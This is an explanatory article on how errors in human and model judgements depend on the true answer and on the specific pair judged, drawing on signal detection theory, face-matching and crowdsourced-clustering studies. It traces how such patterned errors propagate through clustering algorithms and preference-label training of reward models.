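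The analysis covered only 11 examiners, three of whom recognised mock cases. The cases they recognised may also have differed from the rest. One examiner identified a test by the smell of the gun, and the laboratory has struggled to make test bullets look as damaged as those from real shootings. The journal has opened an investigation after receiving complaints about the paper.

If the effect is real, published studies overstate how often examiners abstain in casework. They may also overstate how strongly an abstention favours one answer. If knowing about the test raises both inconclusive rates by the same proportion, the factor of 4.7 would be the same in casework, but if it mainly discourages eliminations, the factor would be smaller in casework.

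## Why errors depend on the true answer and on the pair shown

The bird-song participants misjudged true must-links about three times as often as true cannot-links, and firearm examiners withhold a verdict more often when the guns differ. Signal detection theory, psychology's standard account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, predicts unequal error rates even for people who judge as well as they can, so these differences need not come from carelessness. The theory also explains why some pairs mislead nearly everyone.

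### A threshold for "same"

The theory assumes that a person who looks at a pair forms an impression of how similar the items are, and that this impression varies. It also assumes that the person answers "same" if the impression is above a threshold, called the criterion, and "different" if it is below.

Suppose the impression is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and averages +1 for pairs that belong together and −1 for pairs that do not. The person's sensitivity is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which here is 2.

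With a criterion of 0, the person wrongly says "different" about 16% of the same pairs and wrongly says "same" about 16% of the different pairs. If the person becomes stricter about saying "same" and moves the criterion to 0.5, the error rate rises to 31% on same pairs and falls to 7% on different pairs, even though their ability to tell the items apart has not changed.

For a sensitivity d and a criterion c, the rates are

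missed "same" = Φ(c − d/2)

false "same" = Φ(−c − d/2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The two rates are equal only if c is 0, and any other criterion produces class-conditional error. Adding a second threshold, as in the indecision model, makes room for "don't know", and a very strict threshold for eliminations produces the firearm examiners' pattern.

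### Where to put the criterion

The best criterion depends on how common each true answer is. An impression of strength x is e^(dx) times as probable for a same pair as for a different pair. If there are R different pairs for every same pair, "same" is more likely to be right whenever e^(dx) is greater than R. The criterion with the fewest errors is therefore

c = ln(R)/d.

This is 0 when there are equal numbers of same and different pairs. It is 1.1 for a person with a sensitivity of 2 when different pairs outnumber same pairs nine to one, as in the invented table of photograph judgements.

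| Criterion | Missed "same" | False "same" | All errors, half the pairs same | All errors, one pair in ten same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 7% | 31% | 19% | 28% |
| 0 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 7% | 19% | 9.1% |
| 1.1 | 54% | 2% | 28% | 7.0% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 0.6% | 35% | 7.5% |

When one pair in ten is a same pair, the criterion that minimises total errors misses more than half of the same pairs. It still produces fewer errors than always answering "different", which would be wrong 10% of the time. A person with equal error rates for both kinds of pair would make more than twice as many errors as someone using the best criterion, so uniform errors would be a sign of poor judgement on such data.

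The formula weights both mistakes equally. If calling a same pair "different" did nine times as much harm as calling a different pair "same", the best criterion would return to 0.

### The bird-song participants' criterion

Researchers estimate sensitivity and the criterion by working backwards from the error rates. Let H be the share of same pairs that people called "same", F the share of different pairs that they called "same", and z the inverse of Φ. Then

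d = z(H) − z(F) and c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2.

In the study by Pei and colleagues, H was 81.5% and F was 6.3%, which gives a sensitivity of 2.4 and a criterion of 0.32. There were 3.3 different pairs for every same pair, so the best criterion was 0.49. The participants were strict, but slightly less so than was best. Moving to the best criterion would have reduced the average number of mistakes in 225 pairs only from 20.5 to about 19.9.

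These estimates treat six people as one, which can be misleading. If two people both had a sensitivity of 2, but one had a criterion of 1 and the other a criterion of −1, pooling their answers would give a sensitivity of 1.3 and a criterion of 0. Both values would be wrong for both people.

### People have their own criteria

Criteria differ widely between people. In *A criterion-placement theory of face matching*, by Baker, Mondloch and colleagues, 548 people judged whether two photographs of strangers showed the same person. In the first of two experiments, 249 people took one test with photographs from a single day and another with everyday photographs from different days. In the second, 299 people took a test with the single-day photographs and another that paired student identity cards with later portraits.

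On the everyday photographs, the average sensitivity was 0.97, and the criterion varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.45. According to the model, a person of average sensitivity whose criterion is one standard deviation below the average misses 17% of the same-person pairs and falsely accepts 49% of the different-person pairs. A person with the same sensitivity whose criterion is one standard deviation above the average misses 48% and falsely accepts 18%. The two error rates in their confusion matrices are nearly swapped, although both people recognise faces equally well.

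People who set a strict criterion for one set of photographs tended to set a strict one for the other. The correlation between people's criteria on the two tests was 0.59 in the first experiment and 0.55 in the second.

Baker and colleagues examined why people who are good at spotting matches are not the same people who are good at spotting mismatches. Across the four sets of results, the correlation between the two kinds of accuracy ranged from −0.05 to −0.42, but rose to between 0.28 and 0.61 after they statistically removed differences in the criterion. They conclude that one ability underlies both kinds of accuracy, and that differences in the criterion hide it.

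Part of this change is built into the calculation, because Baker and colleagues estimated the criterion from the same answers. As a check, they adjusted the first experiment's results with criteria from a second session a week later. The correlations were then only 0.18 and 0.12, and the second could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the drop to the extra measurement noise. That is plausible, but the evidence for lasting personal criteria is stronger than the evidence for a single ability.

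If the bird-song participants' criteria varied this much, their true sensitivity was about 2.7 and their average criterion about 0.35. The best criterion would then be about 0.45, so they would have been even closer to it than they appear in the pooled figures.

### Pairs that mislead most people

The model has so far given every same pair an average impression of +1. Real pairs differ, because lighting, expression, camera angle and age can make one person look like two, and two strangers can look alike. If each pair has its own average impression, a person with a criterion of 0.5 makes these errors:

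| Average impression of the pair | Error rate if the items belong together | Error rate if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 93% | 7% |
| 0 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 31% | 69% |
| 2 | 7% | 93% |

These errors are instance-dependent because the chance of a mistake depends on how far the pair is from the criterion and on which side it falls. People give split answers for pairs near the criterion and mostly wrong answers for pairs on the wrong side of it. Error rates on the wrong side therefore violate the assumption in clustering theory that every error rate is below one half.

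Taking a majority vote among more people makes errors more likely for such pairs. If each person has a 69% chance of being wrong about a pair, a majority of three is wrong 77% of the time. This may explain a finding in *Semisupervised Clustering by Queries and Locally Encodable Source Coding* (Mazumdar and Pal, 2019) that majority voting on answers from Amazon Mechanical Turk sometimes increased the number of errors.

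In the first face-matching experiment, people were worse at telling faces apart in everyday photographs than in single-day ones (sensitivity was 0.97 and 1.73, respectively), but they were about equally strict with both, and the average criterion stayed close to 0. Baker and colleagues also cite several studies in which accuracy on a pair was strongly related to how similar people rated the two faces.

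Some pairs stay unresolved even after many people answer. In *Crowdsourced Clustering via Active Querying*, Chen, Vinayak and Hassibi use one error rate for pairs that belong together and another for pairs that do not, and they extend their analysis to a separate rate for every pair. They tested their method on 473 photographs of three dog breeds, repeating each question to different Mechanical Turk workers until the answers clearly favoured one side. In the run that started with no groups, 134 photographs remained unplaced because as many as 80 answers per comparison did not settle whether they belonged to any of the groups. If every question had the same low error rate, far fewer answers would have been enough.

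### When mismatches are rare

Most face-matching studies show equal numbers of matches and mismatches, but at a passport desk nearly everyone carries their own document. If sensitivity is 2 and one pair in ten is a mismatch, a criterion of −1.1 produces the fewest errors. A screener who used it would wrongly stop only 2% of honest travellers but would let through 54% of those carrying someone else's passport. There would be few errors overall, but most would be failures to stop people the check is meant to catch.

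Participants in Papesh and Goldinger's (2014) *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected* missed 25% of mismatches when mismatches made up half of the pairs. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that they missed nearly 50% when mismatches made up a tenth, and that professionals also miss more mismatches when they are rare.

An earlier study, *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Bindemann, Avetisyan and Blackwell, 2010), found no such effect. In four experiments, people detected mismatches equally well whether these made up 2% or 50% of the pairs. This held both when people could look at all the faces repeatedly and when they had little time.

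Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020) argue in *You shall not pass* that the design may have hidden the effect. Participants first saw 49 pairs, with either 24 mismatches or none, and the comparison depended on a fiftieth pair that was always a mismatch. The faces in this last pair looked much more alike than those in the earlier mismatches, with average similarity ratings of 0.56 versus 0.20. People who had just seen 24 obvious mismatches may have come to expect mismatches to be obvious, and so accepted the last pair.

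Weatherford and colleagues ran three experiments of their own, in which students rated on a six-point scale whether a face matched an identity card:

| Experiment | Students | Photographs | Share of mismatches | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | Same day | 20%, 50% or 80% | After errors |
| 2 | 83 | Different days | 10%, 50% or 90% | After errors, after every answer, or none |
| 3 | 85 | Identity card and a selfie, at least a year apart | 10%, 50% or 90% | After errors, after every answer, or none |

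In the first experiment, people were more willing to call a pair a match when mismatches were rare, and the standard measure of sensitivity did not change, as the criterion model predicts. In the other two experiments, the criterion also shifted, but people became worse at telling matches from mismatches when mismatches were rare, which a model with fixed sensitivity cannot explain. Weatherford and colleagues suggest that feedback on mostly matching pairs teaches people to look for signs of a match and overlook signs of a mismatch.

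In the second experiment, the criterion shifted only for people who received feedback, but in the third it shifted for everyone. Both experiments had nine conditions with only about nine students in each condition, so the lack of a detectable shift without feedback in the second experiment is weak evidence that none occurred.

In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested 78 people who received no feedback but saw a face-recognition program's verdict on each pair. Everyone judged three blocks of 40 pairs, with 50%, 10% and 5% mismatches. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the blocks, but people leaned considerably towards "match" in the two blocks with few mismatches. Those blocks contained only four and two mismatches, so the study could easily have missed a drop in how often people spotted them.

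Together, the studies provide stronger evidence for a shift in the criterion than for any particular number of missed mismatches. That number probably depends on the photographs and on whether people learn how rare mismatches are. Someone who labels pairs without feedback has to infer the proportion of mismatches from their own uncertain answers.

The model also predicts that people with lower sensitivity should adopt a more extreme criterion, because the best criterion is ln(R)/d. With one mismatch in ten, the best criterion is −2.2 for a person with a sensitivity of 1 and −1.1 for a person with a sensitivity of 2. Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Stabile and others in which people who were worse at matching faces did adopt more extreme criteria when matches outnumbered mismatches.

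Irrelevant information can have a similar effect. Trinh, Dunn and White (2022), in *Verifying unfamiliar identities*, found that people were more likely to judge two unfamiliar faces a match after seeing matching names. The names may have lowered the criterion or made the faces seem more alike. We cannot tell which from the answers alone, because raising every impression of similarity by half a unit has the same effect on the error rates as lowering the criterion by half a unit.

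### The same thing or the same kind

People can also answer wrongly because they have different groups in mind, as with the two Sakura Sushi restaurants. This happened when Addanki, Galhotra and Saha (2021), in *How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle*, asked Mechanical Turk workers whether two items were of the same or a similar type. The items included products from Amazon's catalogue and photographs from the Caltech collection, both of which have broader and narrower categories.

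More than 90% of the workers' "same" answers were right. But they recognised only 50% of the product pairs that belonged together, and only 30% of the photograph pairs when the collection was divided into ten groups. The workers tended to say "no" whenever the two items were different things. For example, one of the ten groups contained both frogs and butterflies, but the workers' answers separated them.

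This effect can be large. If a group contains three equally common kinds of animal, and workers say "same" for every pair from one particular kind and for no other pairs, all their "same" answers will be right, but they will find only a third of the pairs that belong together.

In a confusion matrix, a worker who is thinking of narrower groups looks like one with a very strict criterion, but the two need different remedies. A strict worker misses same-group pairs that look less similar than usual, and might relax on learning that same-group pairs are common or that missing them has serious consequences. A worker who is thinking of narrower groups will miss nearly every pair of a frog and a butterfly until someone explains that both animals belong to the same group.

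Addanki and colleagues also asked workers which of two pairs was closer, and built clusters from each kind of answer. The table gives the F-scores, the same measure used for the bird-song clusters. "Tournament" and "sampling" are simpler methods that use the same comparisons as the team's algorithm.

| Dataset | Groups | "Same type?" answers | Comparisons, own algorithm | Comparisons, tournament | Comparisons, sampling |
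|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech photographs | 10 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Caltech photographs | 15 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Caltech photographs | 20 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Tourist monuments | 5 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Amazon products | 7 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Amazon products | 14 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

If the workers were thinking of narrower groups, their answers should fit better as the true groups become narrower. The scores do rise, from 0.45 to 0.58 for the photographs and from 0.48 to 0.72 for the products. But each score for the "same type?" answers comes from a sample of only 150 pairs. If the pairs were chosen at random and the 20 photograph groups were of equal size, the sample would have contained seven or eight pairs that belonged together. The trend is more convincing for the products than for the photographs.

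An example with six images shows why even careful workers cannot answer some of these questions. Two images show the Eiffel Tower in Paris, one shows its replica in Las Vegas, and the others show the Colosseum, Venice and the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The intended groups are Paris, Las Vegas and Italy. A worker who sees only the Colosseum and Venice cannot know that they belong together. Clusters from workers' yes-or-no answers about all 15 pairs had an F-score of 0.40, the same as joining only the two Paris images would score. Clusters from comparisons of distances had an F-score of 1.

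The dog photographs show the same mismatch. They covered three breeds, but the workers' answers produced three large groups, five very small ones and six single photographs. The small groups included poodles that looked unlike the others, slightly darker terriers and terriers with pointed ears. Chen and colleagues note that the answers seem to capture finer distinctions than the breed labels. When they used the same method on 125 photographs of 20 bird species, they got 20 groups, perhaps because species is closer to what people mean by "the same kind of bird".

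### Are relative questions easier?

The success of the comparisons seems to support the common claim that people are better at relative judgements than absolute ones. The criterion model gives one reason to expect fewer errors, and that reason doesn't depend on how hard the items are to see.

In a triplet whose first item belongs with the second and not with the third, the person compares two impressions of similarity, one averaging +1 for the matching pair and one averaging −1 for the other. If the impressions vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, their difference averages 2 with a standard deviation of √2, so the person chooses wrongly 8% of the time. The same person is wrong on 16% of single pairs, even with the best criterion for equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. Errors are rarer on the triplet because exactly one of its two pairs belongs together, so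 the person only has to pick the more similar pair and needs no criterion.

This advantage applies only to triplets with a definite answer, which were a minority in the bird-song study. To recognise that "don't know" is correct, a person must again decide how large a difference has to be to count.

The bird-song answers are compatible with this explanation but do not test it well. A sensitivity of 2.4 on pairs predicts errors on about 4% of definite triplets if people have to choose. The participants got 4 of 270 such triplets backwards and said "don't know" to 56. Their error rate would have been 1.5% if they had answered all 56 correctly, and about 12% if they had guessed. The prediction falls between these figures, so the data can be explained without any special talent for relative judgement.

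Addanki and colleagues compared ratings and relative judgements more directly. When workers rated the similarity of two items from 1 to 10, their estimates were within 20% of the correct distance for identical things but up to 50% off for other pairs. When workers instead chose the closer of two pairs, and the majority of three decided each answer, accuracy averaged above 83% on all four datasets (the photographs, products, monuments and US cities).

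Accuracy on these comparisons fell as low as 50%, no better than guessing, when both distances were in the same range. With the Caltech photographs, people made almost no errors once one distance was more than 1.45 times the other, and the results for cities and monuments were similar. The criterion model would predict a smoother decline in errors. For example, if a person's impression of the ratio varies enough to make 2% of answers wrong at a ratio of 1.45, then 30% will be wrong at 1.1 and half at 1.

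Errors on the Amazon products, by contrast, remained common at all distances, so Addanki and colleagues used an algorithm that assumes a constant error rate. Amazon's catalogue, which supplied the true distances, may place some products far apart that shoppers consider similar, or close together that shoppers consider barely related. Workers would then make "errors" even on comparisons that seemed obvious to them.

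The clustering scores make relative questions look better than the answers alone would justify. For the comparisons, Addanki and colleagues trained a classifier on a few hundred crowd answers and used it to predict the rest, while the scores for the "same type?" questions come directly from the 150 sampled pairs. They also tried a classifier for those questions, but its answers were worse. The scores also depend on the algorithm, since with 14 product groups the "same type?" answers scored 0.72, higher than both simpler methods that used comparisons.

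Much of the benefit of comparisons probably comes from sparing workers the question of how broad a group should be. A worker can say that the Colosseum is closer to Venice than to Las Vegas without knowing how many groups there will be. The program is given that number and sets the boundaries. Comparisons are therefore a good choice when the groups are hard to explain, but the benefit may be much smaller when people already know what the groups are.

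Absolute questions also differ in difficulty. Mazumdar and Pal gave ten volunteers 1,000 pairs drawn from 100 action films and 100 romantic films. The volunteers made 234 mistakes when asked whether the two films were of the same genre, but 105 when asked whether both were action films. Mazumdar and Pal explain that a person who recognises one film as a romance can correctly answer "no" to the second question without knowing the other film.

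A simple calculation supports them. Suppose people misjudge each film's genre with a fixed probability, independently of the other film. The 234 mistakes imply a probability of 13.5% per film, which predicts 126 mistakes on the action question, not far from the actual 105. The calculation also predicts an error rate of 25% when the true answer to the action question is "yes" and 8% when it is "no". This imbalance arises because a correct "yes" requires people to be right about both films, whereas a correct "no" often requires them to be right about only one, so it does not depend on a criterion.

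## What patterned errors do to clustering

Suppose a collection has 50 groups of equal size, and someone judging random pairs is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the items belong together. Only 2% of the pairs are true must-links. In 10,000 pairs, this person correctly links 190 of the 200 that belong together and wrongly links 490 of the 9,800 that do not. So 490 of the 680 must-link answers, or 72%, are false, compared with 10 of the 9,320 cannot-link answers.

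These errors are uniform, so the imbalance comes entirely from the number of groups. With k equal groups and an error rate of e, the share of must-link answers that are false is

(k − 1)e / ((k − 1)e + 1 − e).

At e = 0.05, this is 5% with two groups, 32% with ten and 91% with 200.

A stricter criterion for saying "same" makes must-links more reliable, but it also makes people miss more of the true ones. With 50 groups, a person with the same sensitivity would have to miss about half of the true must-links to get 95% of their must-link answers right. Most programs instead ask about similar items first rather than random pairs. This raises the share of true must-links among the pairs, but the remaining mismatches are lookalikes, which people are more likely to get wrong.

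### How one wrong answer spreads

Clustering programs save questions by inferring some answers from others. Soenen, Dumančić and colleagues, in *Tackling Noise in Active Semi-Supervised Clustering*, give the two rules:

- if A belongs with B, and B belongs with C, then A belongs with C;
- if A belongs with B, and B does not belong with C, then A does not belong with C.

Two cannot-links imply nothing about the third pair. With these rules, nine must-links are enough to join ten items, which form 45 pairs.

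The rules that propagate correct links also propagate false ones. If a program has correctly assembled two groups of ten, one false must-link between them creates 100 false pairs. If it has assembled two halves of a group of ten, one false cannot-link between them separates 25 pairs that belong together. For groups of size s, a false must-link creates at most s² false pairs, and a false cannot-link separates at most s²/4 true pairs.

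The damage also depends on the order of the questions. Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, study programs that accept every answer, skip any question whose answer they can infer, and never revisit a decision. If ten records all describe the same person, a program could compare one record, the pivot, with each of the other nine. A wrong answer of "different" then cuts off a single record and separates 9 pairs. The program could instead compare the records in a chain, each with the next. A wrong answer at either end of the chain also separates 9 pairs, but one in the middle separates 25.

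A mistake on any of the other 36 pairs does no harm, because the program never queries them. If every pair is equally likely to be the one a person would get wrong, the average damage is 1.8 pairs for the pivot and 3.7 for the chain.

Gui and Shen prove that starting with a pivot is the best order for such programs when all the records belong together and errors are rare, independent and equally likely on every pair. The average damage then stays below 2 for any group size, whereas in a random order it grows with the cube root of the group's size. The pivot order also did better at higher error rates in their simulations. With 100 records and 10% of answers wrong, it separated 17% of the pairs, compared with 46% for a random order.

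Asking about the most similar pairs first is common, but in theory it can be much worse. If the records differ along a single dimension, this order produces a chain, and the average damage with 100 records is about 34 pairs.

### Language models as judges

The theory assumes uniform errors, so Gui and Shen also tested the orders on answers from a language model. They used Cora, a collection of citation records in which several records can describe the same paper. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, judged 62,423 pairs of records from 23 papers. Both records in each pair described the same paper, and the model got 6.6% wrong.

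The researchers then shuffled the errors at random among the pairs for each paper, keeping their number the same. The table shows how many wrong pairs each order produced for every wrong answer the model gave:

| Location of the errors | Pivot first | Random order | Most similar first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model made them | 1.37 | 2.19 | 0.85 |
| Shuffled | 1.73 | 3.55 | 3.48 |

Asking about similar pairs first did about twice as much damage as using a pivot when the errors were shuffled, but the least damage with the real errors. The model seldom misjudged very similar records, so only 2.2% of the answers this order relied on were wrong, compared with 8.4% for the pivot order. A simulation with uniform errors would have overstated the harm fourfold.

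The test covered only 23 papers, and the difference between the pivot and similarity orders could be due to chance. It also contained no pairs from different papers. When Gui and Shen mixed similar papers together, the pivot order produced the fewest wrong pairs (2,603), compared with 2,759 for the similarity order and 3,347 for a random one. The similarity order produced the most false merges because it also placed lookalike records of different papers early.

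Gui and Shen fixed the model's answers in advance, so a mistake could spread but could not cause new ones. In practice, one mistake can lead to others. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed language models verified records of a French company and asked whether a new record belonged to it. They used 266 companies and varied only the number of verified records. When this number rose from 1 to 16, the rate at which six open-weight models wrongly accepted records of similarly named companies rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5's false acceptance rate rose from 0.5% to 24.5%.

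The models also accepted far more true matches, but their ability to tell true matches from false ones improved only a little. In signal detection terms, their criterion for "same" fell as the group grew. Repeating one record 16 times did not have this effect. Different records give a new record more chances to share a word, a city or a legal form with a record in the group.

One false merge also made others more likely. Han and colleagues replaced one of four verified records with a record from another company, then offered the models a second record from that company. One model's acceptance rate rose from 31% to 55%, and the rate increased for all six open-weight models. Such errors are not independent, and they depend on more than the two items being compared.

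False matches did not rise with group size on Czech and Bulgarian records, where a full address was usually enough to identify a company, but a false merge still made further ones more likely. The best remedy for the French records was to raise the score required for a match, using a cut-off chosen on labelled data. For five of the six models, this found 1.3 to 2.1 times as many true matches as comparing each new record only with the group's first record, with no detectable loss of precision.

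### Rules or evidence

COP-KMeans treats every answer as a rule, so it stops without producing a clustering if the answers leave an item with no permitted group. COBRAS, a method that chooses its own questions, also tries to satisfy every answer. Soenen and colleagues tested it on 21 clustering tasks with 200 questions each. When 10% of the answers were wrong at random, its average adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect clustering and averages 0 for random ones, fell by half. COBRAS is vulnerable partly because it asks few questions, which leaves it little to check an answer against.

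Other methods treat answers as evidence. PCKMeans, for example, penalises contradicting an answer but still allows it if the items' features point strongly enough the other way. *An algorithm for clustering with confidence-based must-link and cannot-link constraints* (Baumann and Hochbaum, 2022) presents a method that lets users mark some answers as certain and give each of the others a confidence between 0 and 1. In tests on three small datasets, these weights were particularly helpful when many answers were wrong. But the researchers generated the confidence values together with the errors, and people's confidence may be a poorer guide to which of their answers are wrong.

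Soenen and colleagues object that penalties depend on how well an answer fits the features, even though people are asked in order to correct groupings based on those features. The objection is stronger when errors are patterned. A random false must-link usually joins two dissimilar items and so fits the features poorly, but a person's false must-link is more likely to join lookalikes and so fit them well. Filters that discard unusual answers have the same problem. One earlier method that Soenen and colleagues describe drops the half of the answers that least resemble others of the same type, which could remove correct answers about unusual pairs and keep typical mistakes.

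Experiments with random errors may make penalty methods look safer than they would be with human errors. For example, *A Framework for Deep Constrained Clustering* (2021) trained a neural network on 6,000 answers after flipping some at random. The network put most of the pairs with false must-links in separate clusters. It would probably have put more of these pairs together if their items had looked alike.

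### Which mistake does more harm?

False must-links can spread further than false cannot-links, but experimental results differ on which error is worse. *An Experimental Study of Semi-supervised Clustering Performance* (2024) tested six methods, including COP-KMeans, PCKMeans and ITML, on small datasets of irises, wines and wheat seeds. Each run used 50 must-links and 50 cannot-links, up to 20 of them wrong, and the study repeated each setting with 30 different sets of answers. Errors usually lowered the scores considerably, and false must-links did more harm than false cannot-links. ITML and MMC, which both learn a measure of distance, coped better with false cannot-links. RCA, which also learns one, ignores cannot-links.

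One reason is that must-links are more informative. Each of these datasets has three groups. If the groups are equal in size and one item's group is known, a must-link settles where the other item belongs, while a cannot-link leaves two possibilities. The must-link provides 1.58 bits and the cannot-link 0.58, so a false must-link can do more harm to a method that trusts both. The study also found that cannot-links alone sometimes gave worse results than no answers, even when all of them were correct.

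The neural network in *A Framework for Deep Constrained Clustering*, by contrast, satisfied most of the false cannot-links, often by moving an item out of its correct group into another that contained similar items. The researchers attribute the damage to these moves.

In theory, too, neither false "same" answers nor false "different" answers are always worse. DePavia, Medrano Martín del Campo and Tani, in *Optimal Algorithms for Learning Partitions with Faulty Oracles*, study how many extra questions an algorithm needs to guarantee the correct groups despite a limited number of wrong answers. If the algorithm knows that n items form k groups, it needs about n − k more questions to guard against each additional false "same" answer and about k² more for each additional false "different" answer, ignoring constant factors. Roughly speaking, n − k items join a group because of a "same" answer,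 while "different" answers must establish that the k groups are distinct from one another.

For 1,000 items in 10 groups, guarding against false "same" answers takes about 990 questions, and guarding against false "different" answers takes about 100. With 100 groups, the order reverses, to about 900 and 10,000 questions respectively. These results assume that the algorithm can repeat a question and may get a different answer.

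### When asking again does not help

A persistent error recurs whenever the same question is repeated. Mazumdar and Saha assume that all errors persist, which is why their guarantee excludes very small groups. Gupta, Staar and de Sainte Marie (2024), in *Clustering Items From Adaptively Collected Inconsistent Feedback*, assume instead that each repetition draws a fresh answer, which is "same" with probability p for pairs that belong together and with a smaller probability q for other pairs.

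If errors are independent each time a question is repeated, enough repetitions let their algorithm find the correct groups with any chosen level of confidence below certainty, even if some groups contain only two items. It can also succeed when people are usually wrong about pairs that belong together. Suppose the chance of a "same" answer is 30% for matching pairs (p) and 10% for other pairs (q). A majority vote would call every pair "different", but after 100 repetitions the matching pairs would have about 30 "same" answers each and the others about 10. If errors persist, each pair provides at most one bit of information, however many times the question is repeated. DePavia and colleagues point out that no algorithm can then guarantee the exact groups, even if there are few errors.

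Asking several people has the same limit when an item misleads everyone. In the earlier example with 50 groups and a 5% error rate, if every answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a majority vote of five people on each pair cuts the share of false must-links from 72% to about 5%. But if 5% of the matching pairs and 5% of the non-matching pairs mislead everyone, and the rest mislead nobody, the share stays at 72% however many people vote. A confusion matrix made from one answer per pair would look the same in both cases.

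In the study by Addanki and colleagues, workers recognised as few as 30% of the matching photograph pairs. If every matching pair had a 30% chance of a "same" answer, asking repeatedly would eventually reveal the groups. But the workers had narrower groups in mind, so most of them would probably have given the same wrong answer again.

Asking about a different pair may be more useful than asking about the same pair again. If two photographs of one woman look unlike each other, a third taken at a time between the two may resemble both. This helps only if the new pairs do not mislead people for the same reason as the original pair.

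### Contradictions in a cycle

Answers about other pairs can also expose a mistake by contradicting it. Soenen and colleagues prove that a set of answers is contradictory exactly when it contains a cycle with one cannot-link and otherwise only must-links. To complete such cycles, their program queries pairs whose answers it could already infer.

Suppose photographs A, B and C show one man and D shows his brother. A user correctly links A with B and B with C, but wrongly links C with D. The program infers that A and D show the same man. It can then check in three steps:

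1. It asks about A and D, and the user says "different". The cycle A–B–C–D now has one cannot-link, so at least one of its four answers is wrong. If all errors are equally likely, each of the four is equally suspect.
2. It asks about A and C, and the user says "same". Only a mistake about C and D or about A and D could now explain the contradiction by itself.
3. It asks about B and D, and the user says "different". A mistake about C and D is now the only single error that fits.

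If every answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and all consistent sets of answers are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the user was wrong about C and D and right about the other five pairs is 89%. The program can then correct the answer about C and D.

Soenen and colleagues added this procedure to COBRAS, and its scores stayed fairly stable with up to 10% random errors. At a 5% error rate, on most datasets, it found more than 93% of the wrong answers it checked for, and more than 95% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The researchers gave the program the true error rate and generated the errors independently at that rate. They acknowledge that real users' errors would probably not follow this pattern, since some pairs are easier to judge than others.

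*TransClean* (2025) applies a similar check to matches made by a program, looking for groups in which the program does not classify every pair as a match. Adding data sources usually creates more chances for false matches, but it also gives this check more pairs to test.

Patterned errors can make error correction go wrong. Suppose four photographs show one man at the ages of 10, 20, 30 and 40. A user says "same" for photographs ten years apart and "different" for larger gaps, so all three "different" answers are wrong. Under uniform noise, the simplest explanation is that the photographs show two people, one aged 10 and 20 and the other aged 30 and 40. The user would then have made only one mistake, linking the photographs at 20 and 30. At a 5% error rate, the answers are 361 times as probable under this explanation as under the truth. A program that assumes uniform noise would therefore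 overturn the correct answer about the photographs at 20 and 30 and keep all three wrong ones.

A model with a separate rate for each kind of error could lead to the right conclusion. If users wrongly say "same" about 1% of non-matching pairs and miss 30% of matching ones, these answers are about twice as probable when all four photographs show one man.

Other errors produce no contradictions. A worker who always separates frogs from butterflies gives consistent answers, as does a user who takes two brothers for one man in every photograph, or someone who mistakes one husky for a wolf and answers every question accordingly. *Semi-Supervised Clustering via Information-Theoretic Markov Chain Aggregation* (2021) makes the same observation about constraints derived from wrong item labels, which conflict with the true groups but not with one another. More redundant questions would only increase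 a program's confidence in these mistakes. Detecting them requires information from outside the answers, such as a few pairs whose true groups are known.

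## What patterned errors do to reward models

Uniform flips shrink the majority of preference labels favouring the better reply but don't reverse it, so with enough labels a reward model can usually learn which reply is better. If errors are concentrated on certain pairs, more labels may not help, even if the overall error rate is the same.

### Two datasets with the same error rate

Suppose everyone would agree on the better reply in every pair, but 10% of the recorded labels are wrong. In a uniform dataset, each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. In a patterned dataset, one pair in eight is misleading. Labels for those pairs are wrong 80% of the time, and all other labels are right. The overall error rate is still 10% (12.5% × 80%).

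The table shows the share of pairs on which most labels favour the worse reply:

| Labels per pair | Uniform dataset | Patterned dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 11.8% |
| 25 | Less than 0.0001% | 12.5% |

Extra labels remove nearly all the mistakes from the uniform dataset but slightly increase their number in the patterned one, just as majority votes can reduce accuracy on misleading photographs.

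The formula for uniform flips explains this if e stands for the flip rate of one particular pair. With s as the true share of people who prefer reply A and q as the share of labels that favour it,

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(s − 1/2).

At e = 0.8, the factor 1 − 2e is −0.6, so the labels reverse the majority preference. If 90% of people truly prefer A, 82% of the labels favour it when e is 0.1, but only 26% when e is 0.8. A reward model that fits the labels at e = 0.8 scores A about one point below B, when A should score 2.2 points above.

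Correcting for the average flip rate makes this worse. Robust DPO with e set to 0.1 assumes that flips have pulled every share towards one half. It therefore adjusts 26% down to 20%, which increases the model's confidence in the wrong reply.

Whether a reward model learns the wrong order also depends on whether the features it uses to score replies distinguish the misleading pairs from the rest. If they don't, the model is trained on about one wrong label in ten everywhere and learns the right order for all pairs. But if the misleading pairs are all medical questions where the correct answer is less reassuring than the wrong one, the model can learn a separate rule for medical questions that scores the wrong answer higher.

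### What the theory guarantees

Gao et al. (2024) reported that flipped labels can seriously harm language models trained on preferences, and that the harm varies between datasets. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2026) cite these findings as something theory had not yet explained, and they prove a guarantee for DPO and several related methods.

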